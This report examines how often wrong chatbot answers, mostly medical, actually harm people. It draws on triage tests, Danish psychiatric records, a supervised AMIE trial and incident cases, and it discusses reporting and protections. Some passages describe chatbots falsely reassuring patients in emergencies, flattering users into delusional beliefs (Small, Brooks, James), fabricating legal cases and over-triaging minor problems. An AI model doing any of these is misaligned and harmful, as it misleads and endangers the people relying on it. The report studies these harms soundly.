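Researchers know much more about how often chatbots give wrong medical answers than about how often people act on those answers or are harmed by them. The error rate is a poor guide to the rate of harm, because harm depends mostly on what happens after the chatbot replies.

### From unsafe answers to injuries

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on 222 common health questions in late 2024. Physicians who did not know which chatbot had written each answer judged 5.0 percent of Claude's answers unsafe, 13.1 percent of Llama's and 13.5 percent of those from GPT-4o, which ran ChatGPT at the time. Depending on the chatbot, 22 to 43 percent of answers were problematic in some way, most often because the chatbot had not asked for information it needed.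 Newer models have since replaced all four.

Draelos and colleagues point out that even a 5 percent rate would mean over 2 million unsafe answers a month, because 43 million Americans ask a chatbot a medical question at least monthly. This count is rough, since many people ask more than once and the test used only questions that seek advice. It is even less reliable as a guide to injuries, because the physicians called an answer unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it. For example, GPT-4o suggested drinks such as soup and herbal tea to clear mucus from a child's throat, which could kill a young baby but is ordinary advice for a seven-year-old.

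Estimating injuries requires multiplying the number of unsafe answers by the share that people act on and by the share of those actions that cause harm. The table shows two such calculations. Both start from 2.15 million unsafe answers a month (5 percent of 43 million) and use invented values for the two shares.

| | People act on | Acting causes harm in | People harmed each month |
|---|---|---|---|
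| Low assumptions | 1 answer in 10 | 1 case in 1,000 | 215 |
| High assumptions | 1 answer in 2 | 1 case in 20 | 53,750 |

The error rate is the same in both rows, but the number of people harmed differs by a factor of 250.

Nobody seems to have measured either share for wrong answers in real life. Luettgau and colleagues found that most people said they had followed GPT-4o's personal advice, but that covers good and bad advice alike. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), a German study, suggests that people don't follow only the good advice. In the study, 64 patients rated GPT-4's answers to 100 health questions. They found the 16 answers that at least one specialist considered potentially harmful about as useful as the rest. For 15 of those 16, only one of the three specialists who read the answer was concerned, so some may have been harmless.

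### Error rates in 2026

An independent test of ChatGPT Health produced a much higher figure. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52 percent of emergencies. The figure comes from 64 answers, 33 of them wrong, about only two medical problems: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health told these patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they needed an emergency department. In one answer, it identified an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

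ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in 128 further answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. Its 33 misses were therefore 52 percent of the original 64 answers, but 17 percent of all 192. Neither figure is an estimate for real patients, because the true rate depends on how many of them have asthma attacks and how many have strokes. ChatGPT Health also recommended more care than necessary, usually a visit to a doctor, in 65 percent of answers about minor problems.

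*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* describes another team's test of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 cases.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | All answers within the range doctors accepted | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | One of four letters | 81.8% | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 84.4% | 21% |
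| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

All the answers counted as errors in the worst result, the 50 percent, told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no such category, so the graders filed them under "within 24 to 48 hours". Many free-text answers also asked the patient to check for a particular sign and seek more urgent care if it was present. In a real conversation the patient could have replied, but the test ended after one message. The team could not get access to ChatGPT Health, so its results cannot rule out similar errors in that product. They do show that changing only the form of the answer can more than double the error rate.

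Ramaswamy also found a result that the format of the answers does not explain. One message came from a man with suicidal thoughts who had considered a specific method. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis line banner in all 16 versions that described only his symptoms and history. When the researchers added normal blood test results, the banner appeared in none of the 16.

The 2026 paper *Large language models for late-life depression* reports major safety errors in 5.6 percent of answers from ChatGPT, 10.0 percent from Gemini and 16.7 percent from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. This range is close to the one Draelos and colleagues found in 2024, but the similarity does not mean that chatbots have stopped improving, because the 2026 questions were about a single, risky condition.

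OpenAI announced in June, in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), that a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Incorrect health statements had fallen by 71 percent in two months, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*. That figure does not show how many errors remain, since the rate could have fallen from 10 percent to 2.9 percent or from 1 percent to 0.3 percent.

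OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, does not establish how often wrong answers lead to harm either. OpenAI built the main safety tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. It also had to correct the model's scores on HealthBench, its test of health answers, after setting up the evaluation wrongly. Draelos and colleagues have a more basic objection to HealthBench. The test penalises unsafe advice only if clinicians had listed it beforehand as a wrong answer to the question, and there are far too many ways to give bad advice for any such list to cover them.

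Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but no independent group seems to have published an error rate for a representative sample of the health questions people ask.

### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

The best count of harm comes from psychiatric records. Olsen and two colleagues searched the notes of all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 1, 2022 and June 12, 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each. These terms appeared in 181 of the 10.7 million notes, concerning 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes separately, then agreed that 38 patients had used chatbots in ways that might have harmed their mental health. The largest group, 11 patients, had delusions. Six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders.

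The 38 make up about 7 in every 10,000 patients, which is almost certainly too low a rate for chatbot users. Many of the patients probably never used a chatbot, and ChatGPT did not exist for the first three months of the period. If one patient in five used a chatbot, the rate among users would be 35 in 10,000. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini or "AI". The count also leaves out people who never reached psychiatric care. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, believes that far more cases have gone undetected, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

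But some of the 38 may not belong in a count of harm from wrong answers. The researchers included patients who had delusions about a chatbot, used one compulsively to check things, or asked one about suicide methods, all of which can happen without the chatbot saying anything false. The researchers also can't tell from the notes how the patients would have fared without a chatbot, and they stress that they have not proved cause and effect.

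The same notes describe 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to understand their symptoms. Staff may be less likely to write down a helpful conversation than a worrying one, so the similar counts of 38 and 32 are weak evidence that harmful and constructive use are about equally common.

### A hundred patients with a doctor watching

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system called AMIE on 100 patients at a Boston clinic. Before an urgent care appointment, each patient typed out their problem to AMIE, which asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses. A doctor watched each conversation live and had instructions to stop it if the patient became very distressed or seemed at risk of harm.

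The doctors never had to stop a conversation, but they spoke up three times: once to check a patient's symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE for saying that a past operation was still to come.

This is encouraging, but 100 conversations can reveal only common problems. If something never happens in *n* independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 percent confidence), which here is 3 percent. Even if only one in a million of the people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week came to serious harm, that would be more than 200 people a week. A trial would need about 3 million patients to have a 95 percent chance of including even one such case.

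The patients were also at relatively low risk. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant women and people seeking help with their mental health. AMIE was designed to take a full history before suggesting a diagnosis, while the chatbots that Draelos and colleagues tested nearly always answered at once. Every patient also had an appointment within five days with a doctor who could correct a mistake, while someone asking ChatGPT about a symptom at home may have no appointment.

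### What users complain about

App reviews and online forums record errors that users noticed. Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, collected 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps and used keywords to find about 20,000 that seemed to complain of false or nonsensical output. A program ranked these by how likely they were to describe a hallucination. The researchers read the top 1,000 and confirmed 350.

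The study reports that 1.75 percent of the 20,000 flagged reviews describe hallucinations. This figure counts the 350 found among the 1,000 reviews the researchers read and assumes there were none in the other 19,000, so the true share must be higher. It is probably lower than the 35 percent found among the reviews they read, because the program had put the likeliest ones first. Even an exact share of complaints would not show how often the apps were wrong.

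In the study by Massenon and colleagues, wrong facts made up 38 percent of the confirmed reports of hallucination, irrelevant or nonsensical output 25 percent, and invented information 15 percent. The study defines hallucination more broadly than this report does, and some of its cases are pictures, such as a dog with five legs. None of its seven categories covers harmful omission or false reassurance. Users usually can't report omissions because they don't know what the chatbot left out.

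*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots by the type of risk they described. The most common type was unreliable output. But 31 of the 51 forums searched were devoted to AI, and the other 20 covered subjects such as films, jokes and news. None specialised in health or personal finance, so the study probably reflects the complaints of enthusiasts and programmers more than those of people who took bad advice about a medicine.

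### Why reported cases are a skewed sample

Errors go unreported when nobody notices them. Draelos and colleagues doubt that anyone would search the chat history of a patient who has just suffered a catastrophe. Doctors may also not know that a patient used a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, describes a "disclosure gap" between what patients tell a chatbot and what they tell their clinicians. Some patients tell their clinicians that they use a chatbot but not what they discussed with it.

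Of the errors people notice, dramatic ones are much more likely to reach a newspaper or a database. Suppose wrong answers cost 10,000 people a small sum each and kill ten. If one in 1,000 of the small losses and half of the deaths are reported to a database, it will contain ten small losses and five deaths. Deaths would then make up a third of the recorded cases but only 0.1 percent of all cases.

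Incident databases can also misstate the findings they record. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an AI-written entry about the Danish study, states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health and suicides, although the researchers warned that they had not shown cause and effect. A blog post, *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, wrongly gives the number of people in the study as 1.5 million, roughly the population of the region. That would make harm look 28 times rarer than it was among the patients.

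These sources still show what can go wrong. The 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed reveal patterns that no benchmark had covered. But nobody can calculate a rate of harm from such reports without knowing how many people used chatbots and came to no harm. Respondents to the Pearl.com survey did say whether they had lost money, but they decided for themselves what counted as bad advice.

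### The case for mandatory reporting

Manufacturers in the UK and many other countries must tell the government when a medicine or medical device harms someone. The same blog post, from April 2026, argues that chatbot companies should have a similar duty and that users should have an easy way to report problems. The companies hold most of the evidence and treat it as commercially sensitive. Psychiatric Times (2025) published a similar complaint from authors who knew of no systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots.

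Regulators typically treat an AI tool built for health care as a medical device, but a general chatbot such as ChatGPT falls outside those rules because it is not sold for medical use, as *The risks of AI-generated health advice* explains. Some newer laws require limited reporting. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which can include a death or serious harm to someone's health. A 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, but these figures will not measure injuries.

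A reporting duty on companies alone would miss many cases, because OpenAI can see a conversation but usually not what happened to the person afterwards. Hospitals treat the patient without seeing the conversation, as in the Seattle bromide case. A better system would have doctors ask about chatbots when an illness or a delay is hard to explain, and let patients submit the relevant chat with the report. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* similarly calls for future studies to link a model's advice to whether patients sought care and how they fared.

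Mandatory reporting may lead companies to scan private conversations about health in search of incidents. Many reports would also describe coincidences, since some of the millions of people who ask about symptoms each week will fall seriously ill whatever the chatbot tells them. The reports would not give a reliable rate of harm either, because people would report only the cases in which they suspected the chatbot. They would be mainly useful as an early warning. A dozen similar reports about asthma could alert a company to a fault that its tests had missed.

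### Compared with a doctor, a search or no advice

Some people get better care because of a chatbot. Draelos and colleagues list several reported cases, including a boy whose spinal condition ChatGPT helped to identify and a man with dangerous muscle breakdown whom it sent to an emergency department. These stories come mostly from the press and social media, so they are no better evidence than the stories of harm.

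Comparisons with doctors are more systematic, and chatbots often do well in them. In their German study, Armbruster and colleagues also had specialists rate answers that doctors had written to the same 100 questions on a public website. GPT-4 averaged 4.51 out of 5 for correctness and the doctors 3.55, and the specialists found potentially harmful advice less often in GPT-4's answers. Draelos and colleagues assume, without data, that doctors give unsafe answers far less than 5 percent of the time. The German result casts doubt on that assumption for written advice to strangers. A doctor who can examine the patient and read their records should do better than one answering on a website.

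In the Boston trial, where the doctors did see the patients, evaluators who did not know which treatment plans were AMIE's found no significant difference in safety between its plans and the doctors', although the doctors' plans were more practical and cost less. According to The Decoder, answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant ranked above physician-written ones in all five categories of a test, but OpenAI designed the test itself.

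The advantage over a web search is less clear. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people with a chatbot made no better decisions about what to do than people who mostly searched the web. The two are also getting harder to compare, because search engines now put AI answers above their results. The eClinicalMedicine editorial cites a Guardian investigation that found potentially harmful errors in Google's AI summaries about pancreatic cancer and liver tests. Social media may well be worse than chatbots or web searches, since anyone can post health advice there.

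Even an imperfect chatbot may be an improvement for people who would otherwise get no help. In a randomised trial, people who used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, had fewer symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders than people on a waiting list. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, so it cannot show that a chatbot is a good substitute for one. It also does not show that a general chatbot would work as well as Therabot.

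A chatbot can harm some people and still reduce harm overall. Suppose 1,000 people have a symptom that needs prompt care, and 300 of them would stay at home without a chatbot. The chatbot persuades 60 of those 300 to go to hospital but falsely reassures 30 people who would otherwise have gone. The number who stay at home falls from 300 to 270. The 30 have a serious grievance, and some may sue, while many of the 60 will never know they were in danger.

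The balance also differs from person to person. The Swiss patient with double vision already had a doctor's instructions, so ChatGPT's answer took the place of better advice. The same answer might have done less damage to someone who had no doctor and would have ignored the symptom anyway.

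## How visibility and stakes shaped the damage in these cases

The errors that stayed hidden longest did not always do the most damage. A saver who pays too much into an ISA may not hear about the mistake for 18 months, but usually loses little or nothing. The Swiss patient with double vision called an ambulance after about a day, and a stroke in that time could have killed him.

The table compares ten cases. The ISA saver is hypothetical because Which? found that mistake in a test. The two cases marked "alleged" are based on claims in lawsuits. People heard about most of the others because something went wrong, so the table cannot show how common any outcome is.

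| Case | Kind of error | What was at stake | What the user thought was at stake | How the error came to light | Time until then | Damage, and what was undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle man, sodium bromide | Probably harmful omission | His health, possibly his life | A choice of seasoning | Hospital blood tests | About 3 months | Psychosis and 3 weeks in hospital; he recovered |
| Swiss patient, double vision | Harmful omission, false reassurance | A disabling or fatal stroke | Possibly a stroke, but he hoped for something milder | A third spell of symptoms | About 24 hours | A day's delay; no lasting damage |
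| Scott Winters, dizziness (alleged) | False reassurance | His life | An illness he could manage at home | Chest pain and a 911 call | About 5 weeks | Massive lung clots; he survived |
| Engineer with epilepsy (alleged) | False reassurance | Her life | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Death |
| Jake Moffatt, refund | False statement about a real policy | C$651 | The difference between two fares | The airline refused the refund | Up to 3 months | C$651, repaid with interest |
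| Mery Caldass, travel papers | Harmful omission | A holiday | A holiday | Airline staff refused boarding | Hours before the flight | Probably a day's delay |
| Maryia Sinkova, court papers | Fabrication | Her immigration case | Presumably the same | The court identified the invented cases | Unknown | The court struck out her argument |
| ISA saver (hypothetical) | Harmful omission | Usually £240 in tax at most | Nothing | A letter from HMRC | About 18 months | Tax on the interest, if any; the savings are safe |
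| Micky Small, soulmate | Fabrication | Her emotional health | A soulmate, later a career too | An empty beach, then an empty bookstore | Almost 2 months | Grief and therapy; the belief ended |
| Allan Brooks, mathematics | Fabrication, false reassurance | His mental health and his work | A great discovery and the world's security | Gemini's answer in a fresh chat | About 3 weeks | Suicidal thoughts and therapy; the belief ended |

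### Before, during and after the harm

A person can discover an error before acting on it, while the harm is building, or once the harm is over. Discovering it before acting can prevent all the damage, but only if there is still time to do something else. Caldass had already bought flights, booked lodging and planned activities when she learned about the ESTA a few hours before departure, according to VisasNews. She was lucky that an ESTA is quick to get. Sahin (2026) writes in *The Cost of a Denied Boarding is More Than You Think* that the last realistic moment to get an electronic visa is about a week before departure.

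Sahin, who runs a travel-document service at the airline association IATA, estimates that turning away one passenger costs an airline between $2,300 and $16,000. The cost is lowest when the airline catches the problem early and treats the passenger well. These figures are projections, and IATA sells a product for catching such problems, but a missing visa plausibly costs everyone less if it is discovered while the passenger is still at home.

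Harm usually produces signs as it builds, and someone who reads them correctly can stop the damage from growing. But the Seattle man's early symptoms did not obviously point to his salt. Winters felt faint for weeks, and he alleges that ChatGPT had already given him a harmless explanation for it.

Once the harm is done, discovering the error can only help the person recover something or avoid repeating the mistake. According to the tribunal's decision, Air Canada admitted on February 8, 2023, that its chatbot had used misleading words. That was 89 days after the chatbot's reply and long after Moffatt had flown home.

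### A detection score from engineering

For decades, engineers have scored how easily people can catch a failure. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding possible faults in a product or process before they do damage. The US military developed it in the 1940s, according to *FMEA*, a guide from ASQ, an association of quality professionals. A team lists what could go wrong and scores each failure for severity, frequency and detection, usually from 1 to 10. A high detection score means the failure is hard to catch. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and starts with the failures with the highest numbers.

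*Use of failure mode and effect analysis to reduce patient safety risks*, which applies the method to people in China who buy prescription drugs online, defines detection as the chance of catching a failure before its effect becomes evident. In *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a study of how a hospital handles tissue samples during surgery, detection depends on whether staff could catch a failure before it reaches the next step or causes harm. Both definitions cover only early discovery. A wrong answer about a visa would get a poor detection score if the airline desk is the first to catch it, because the traveller has already paid for the trip. Error visibility also covers what happens later, including whether the harm lasts a day or 15 years.

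Multiplying scores for severity, frequency and detection can give misleading priorities. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) point out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that an 8 for severity is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. Suppose a team gives a common, fairly harmless chatbot error 3 for severity, 8 for frequency and 8 for detection, and a rare, dangerous one 8, 3 and 8. Both products are 192. If the team then raises each severity score by one, the product rises to 256 for the fairly harmless error but only to 216 for the dangerous one.

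Shebl and colleagues also compared real incidents with the failures two English hospital teams had predicted when analysing how their hospitals used two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' records, nine were of kinds the teams had not foreseen, and seven of those nine were missed doses. The sample is small, but it suggests that even professionals looking for failures can overlook an omission. Someone reading a chatbot's answer about a headache is even less likely to notice what it leaves out.

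The teams gave severity scores of 5 to 7 to most of the failures they had foreseen, while staff who reported such incidents recorded minor harm or none. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams imagined the worst outcome, while the staff had seen what happened to the patient. Both can be right, because the teams were judging something close to the stakes and the staff were judging the severity of the actual harm.

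Quality Magazine describes a newer industry handbook that sets an "Action Priority" from combinations of ratings. This method suits chatbot errors better than multiplying the ratings into one score, because people need different protection against a large, sudden loss than against a small, hidden one.

### Advice that people cannot judge afterwards

Economists classify goods partly by when buyers can judge them. Buyers can inspect clothes before paying, but they learn what a wine is like by drinking it (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot readily judge even after using them. Car repairs are a standard example, because the owner can tell whether the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part (Chiu and Karni, 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium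 Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*).

A traveller who relies on a chatbot's answer about visas finds out how good it was. Advice to buy a particular fund is harder to judge, because the investor sees her balance go up or down but cannot tell how much of the change is due to the advice.

Whether someone notices that medical advice was wrong can depend on luck. If the Swiss patient's double vision had not come back, he would probably have concluded that ChatGPT was right, even though his risk of a stroke had been the same. He might then have trusted it more the next time. Needless caution is also hard to detect. Someone with a harmless rash who sees a doctor on a chatbot's advice gets better and may never learn that the visit was unnecessary.

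The economic theory is mainly about fraud. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), which studies generative AI in such markets, starts from the standard prediction that, without safeguards, experts who care only about money will give every customer the cheap treatment and charge the high price. A chatbot gains nothing by mistaking a stroke for eye strain, but the patient's lack of knowledge makes an honest mistake as hard to detect as fraud, so some of the remedies still apply.

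*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the advice to have a mechanic put the old part in the trunk of the car. The part proves that the mechanic replaced something, and a customer who knows about cars can see whether it was broken. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot's answer is a link to the official rule, which also helps only those who can understand it.

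Another remedy is to hold the seller liable if the problem remains. This worked for Moffatt because anyone could see that Air Canada had not kept the chatbot's promise. It would do little to help someone in an overpriced fund, because nothing visibly goes wrong.

Customers can also get a second opinion, but that takes time and money. Chiu and Karni's model accounts for this, and in it competition between two suppliers never eliminates fraud. Asking another chatbot takes almost no time or money, but it is a weaker check than having a second mechanic inspect a car. The second chatbot has only what the user types, and it may have learned the same mistake.

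### A simple formula for the damage

The following formula is this report's own illustration, not an established result:

damage = immediate loss + (loss per year × years unnoticed) − what is recovered

Suppose a wrong answer about visas makes a woman miss a flight that cost £1,000, and the airline refunds £200. She learns of the error at the desk, so her damage is £800. A man follows a wrong answer about tax and overpays by £200 a year for 15 years, and gets nothing back. His damage is £3,000, although £200 would hardly have ruined any single year. His loss overtakes hers after four years. (All these figures are invented.)

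The man would save £200 if he were told about his mistake a year earlier, but the woman would save nothing if she were told an hour earlier, in the taxi to the airport.

Late discovery can also reduce what a person gets back. If the tax office refunded only the latest four years, the man would recover £800 and still lose £2,200. If he had noticed within four years, he would have lost nothing.

Some losses compound, so multiplying the first year's loss by the number of years understates them. An investor whose fund charges an extra percentage point a year on her $10,000 is $100 behind after one year. After 30 years she is about $14,200 behind, rather than $3,000, because she has also missed the growth on the money she lost.

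### Where the formula breaks down

Moffatt's case fits the formula well. The loss was C$650.88 and did not grow, and the tribunal ordered Air Canada to repay all of it with interest. The damage is therefore zero, although that doesn't count the emails or the 15 months between the chatbot's answer and the ruling.

The bromide case fits less well. The harm grew with time, but not at a steady rate. The man's bromide level reached 1,700 mg/L after three months. If he ate the same amount every day, he probably passed 500 mg/L, which toxicologists treat as toxic, within four weeks. A steady rise from zero would reach that level at about day 26, and bromide builds up fastest at the beginning, so he probably reached it sooner. If the mistake had been discovered in the first few days, he might have avoided almost all the harm, but by the tenth week he would still have had a toxic dose to clear.

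Some stroke treatments must start within hours of the first symptoms. *Prevalence of delayed diagnosis of acute ischemic stroke*, a study of 408 patients at a Japanese hospital, uses time limits of 4.5 hours for drugs that dissolve a clot, up to 24 hours for removing it and 48 hours for starting aspirin. Doctors diagnosed 49 of the patients late, and 18 patients missed at least one effective treatment as a result. An hour's delay can therefore rule out a treatment if it runs past one of these limits. Otherwise it doesn't change which treatments remain, though brain tissue may be dying in the meantime.

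If the Swiss patient had been having a stroke when he consulted ChatGPT, his 24-hour wait would have put him well past the deadline for clot-dissolving drugs and at the limit for removing the clot. The Japanese figures cover delays by doctors, so they do not measure how often people miss these deadlines by waiting at home.

He suffered no lasting damage, so the formula gives a result close to zero. But suppose 100 people in his position stayed at home and five of them had strokes. The other 95 would also count as unharmed, although all 100 had taken the same risk. The formula measures severity, which is known only afterwards, but people have to choose their protection beforehand, according to the stakes.

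Small's case shows that the loss can continue after the person notices the error. She went on believing in her soulmate for 27 days after the soulmate failed to appear at the beach and ChatGPT apologized. "I was so invested in this life," she told Bond. Bond reports that Small had trained as a crisis hotline counsellor, so even someone with that background could notice the error and go back.

People can also notice an error and be unable to correct it. If savers discover an excess ISA payment after the tax year has ended, HMRC mostly tells them to wait for its letter. In Winters's account, his wife saw that he needed help, but he did not act on it. The formula would be more accurate if it counted the years until someone corrects the error.

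### When people misjudge the stakes

People decide whether to check an answer by what they think they could lose. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5 percent chance that an answer is wrong, and checking it would take ten minutes, which she values at £5. If she believes a mistake would cost her £20, a check that is sure to catch it is worth £1 to her, so she sensibly skips the check. If the mistake would really cost £3,000, the check is worth £150.

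Moffatt and Caldass had a fair idea of what they could lose, probably because fares and hotel rooms have prices. But the Seattle man thought he was only choosing a seasoning, and Winters, by his account, believed ChatGPT when it told him he had a condition he could manage at home. False reassurance is especially dangerous because it also removes the motive to check the answer.

But people who know the stakes are high may still check badly. The Swiss patient suspected a stroke and went looking for a milder explanation. Brooks believed the security of banks and governments depended on him, but he kept taking his doubts to the chatbot that had misled him. Gemini could recognise the fantasy because it got the whole scenario in the first message instead of piece by piece, according to Longreads' *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* (2025).

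Dangerous errors are not reliably easier to notice than trivial ones. Denecke and Gabarron classify both chest pain and a child's high fever as time-critical, but participants in their survey rejected the wrong answer about fever far more often than the one about chest pain.

### Which protection suits which error

Checking an answer is hardly worth the trouble when little is at stake and an error will soon be obvious, as with a recipe or a film recommendation. Saving a screenshot, as Moffatt did, is worthwhile when the answer is a company's promise about its own prices.

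When most of the loss comes as soon as a person acts on an answer, she has to check it first. A traveller should look at the official entry rules before she books, because staff at the airline desk will reliably find the mistake, but too late. Airlines could help by giving specific reminders. Sahin recommends telling a passenger at booking, for example, that she needs an e-visa for Vietnam and that it takes a few days. He argues that passengers ignore general reminders to carry valid documents because they assume their passports are fine. This agrees with the experiments on general and specific warnings, but he reports no trial of it.

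In a possible emergency there is no time to look things up, so the best protection is a rule set beforehand. Someone who has already decided to call an ambulance for sudden weakness or double vision does not need to judge a chatbot's answer while frightened. Such a rule will lead to some unnecessary hospital trips, and Saenger and colleagues warn that overcautious chatbots could also burden hospitals by sending them more patients. An unnecessary trip is clearly less harmful than an untreated stroke, but the balance is much less clear for vague symptoms such as tiredness. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who adopt such a rule keep to it when a chatbot reassures them.

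Small losses that can continue for years warrant a regular review. If the man in the tax example had compared his tax return with the official guidance once a year, he would have lost about £200 instead of £3,000. The review should use a source other than the original chatbot conversation, which may repeat the mistake. The arithmetic is convincing, but the saving depends on people doing the review and understanding what they find. None of the experiments on wrong advice followed people for long enough to test whether they do.

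The hardest errors to guard against have high stakes and no early sign, such as taking the bromide or changing epilepsy medicine. Since people may not feel at risk, a simple rule would be to ask a pharmacist or doctor before swallowing anything new or stopping a prescribed drug, whether or not it seems dangerous. Some changes also need a follow-up test, because the person may feel well while the harm builds.

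A chatbot could do part of the pharmacist's job by asking whether the user means to eat the substance. The case for this is strong, since one question could have exposed the Seattle man's mistake, but no trial seems to have measured how many injuries such questions prevent.

For beliefs like Small's and Brooks's, it may help to decide in advance what would prove the chatbot wrong, and to tell a friend. Small could have agreed with someone before April 27 that an empty beach would prove ChatGPT wrong. That would have made its next excuse harder to accept, though she might not have wanted to agree to this.

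Other people can also disagree with a user when a flattering chatbot does not. James, the New York man who believed his ChatGPT was alive, told Michigan Public that it was hard to have a conversation with any friction in it because ChatGPT is "such a frictionless environment". He values the pushback he gets from the Human Line support group, which has about 200 members. Its moderators say it does not replace professional therapy, and no study seems to have compared its members' recovery with that of non-members who had similar experiences.
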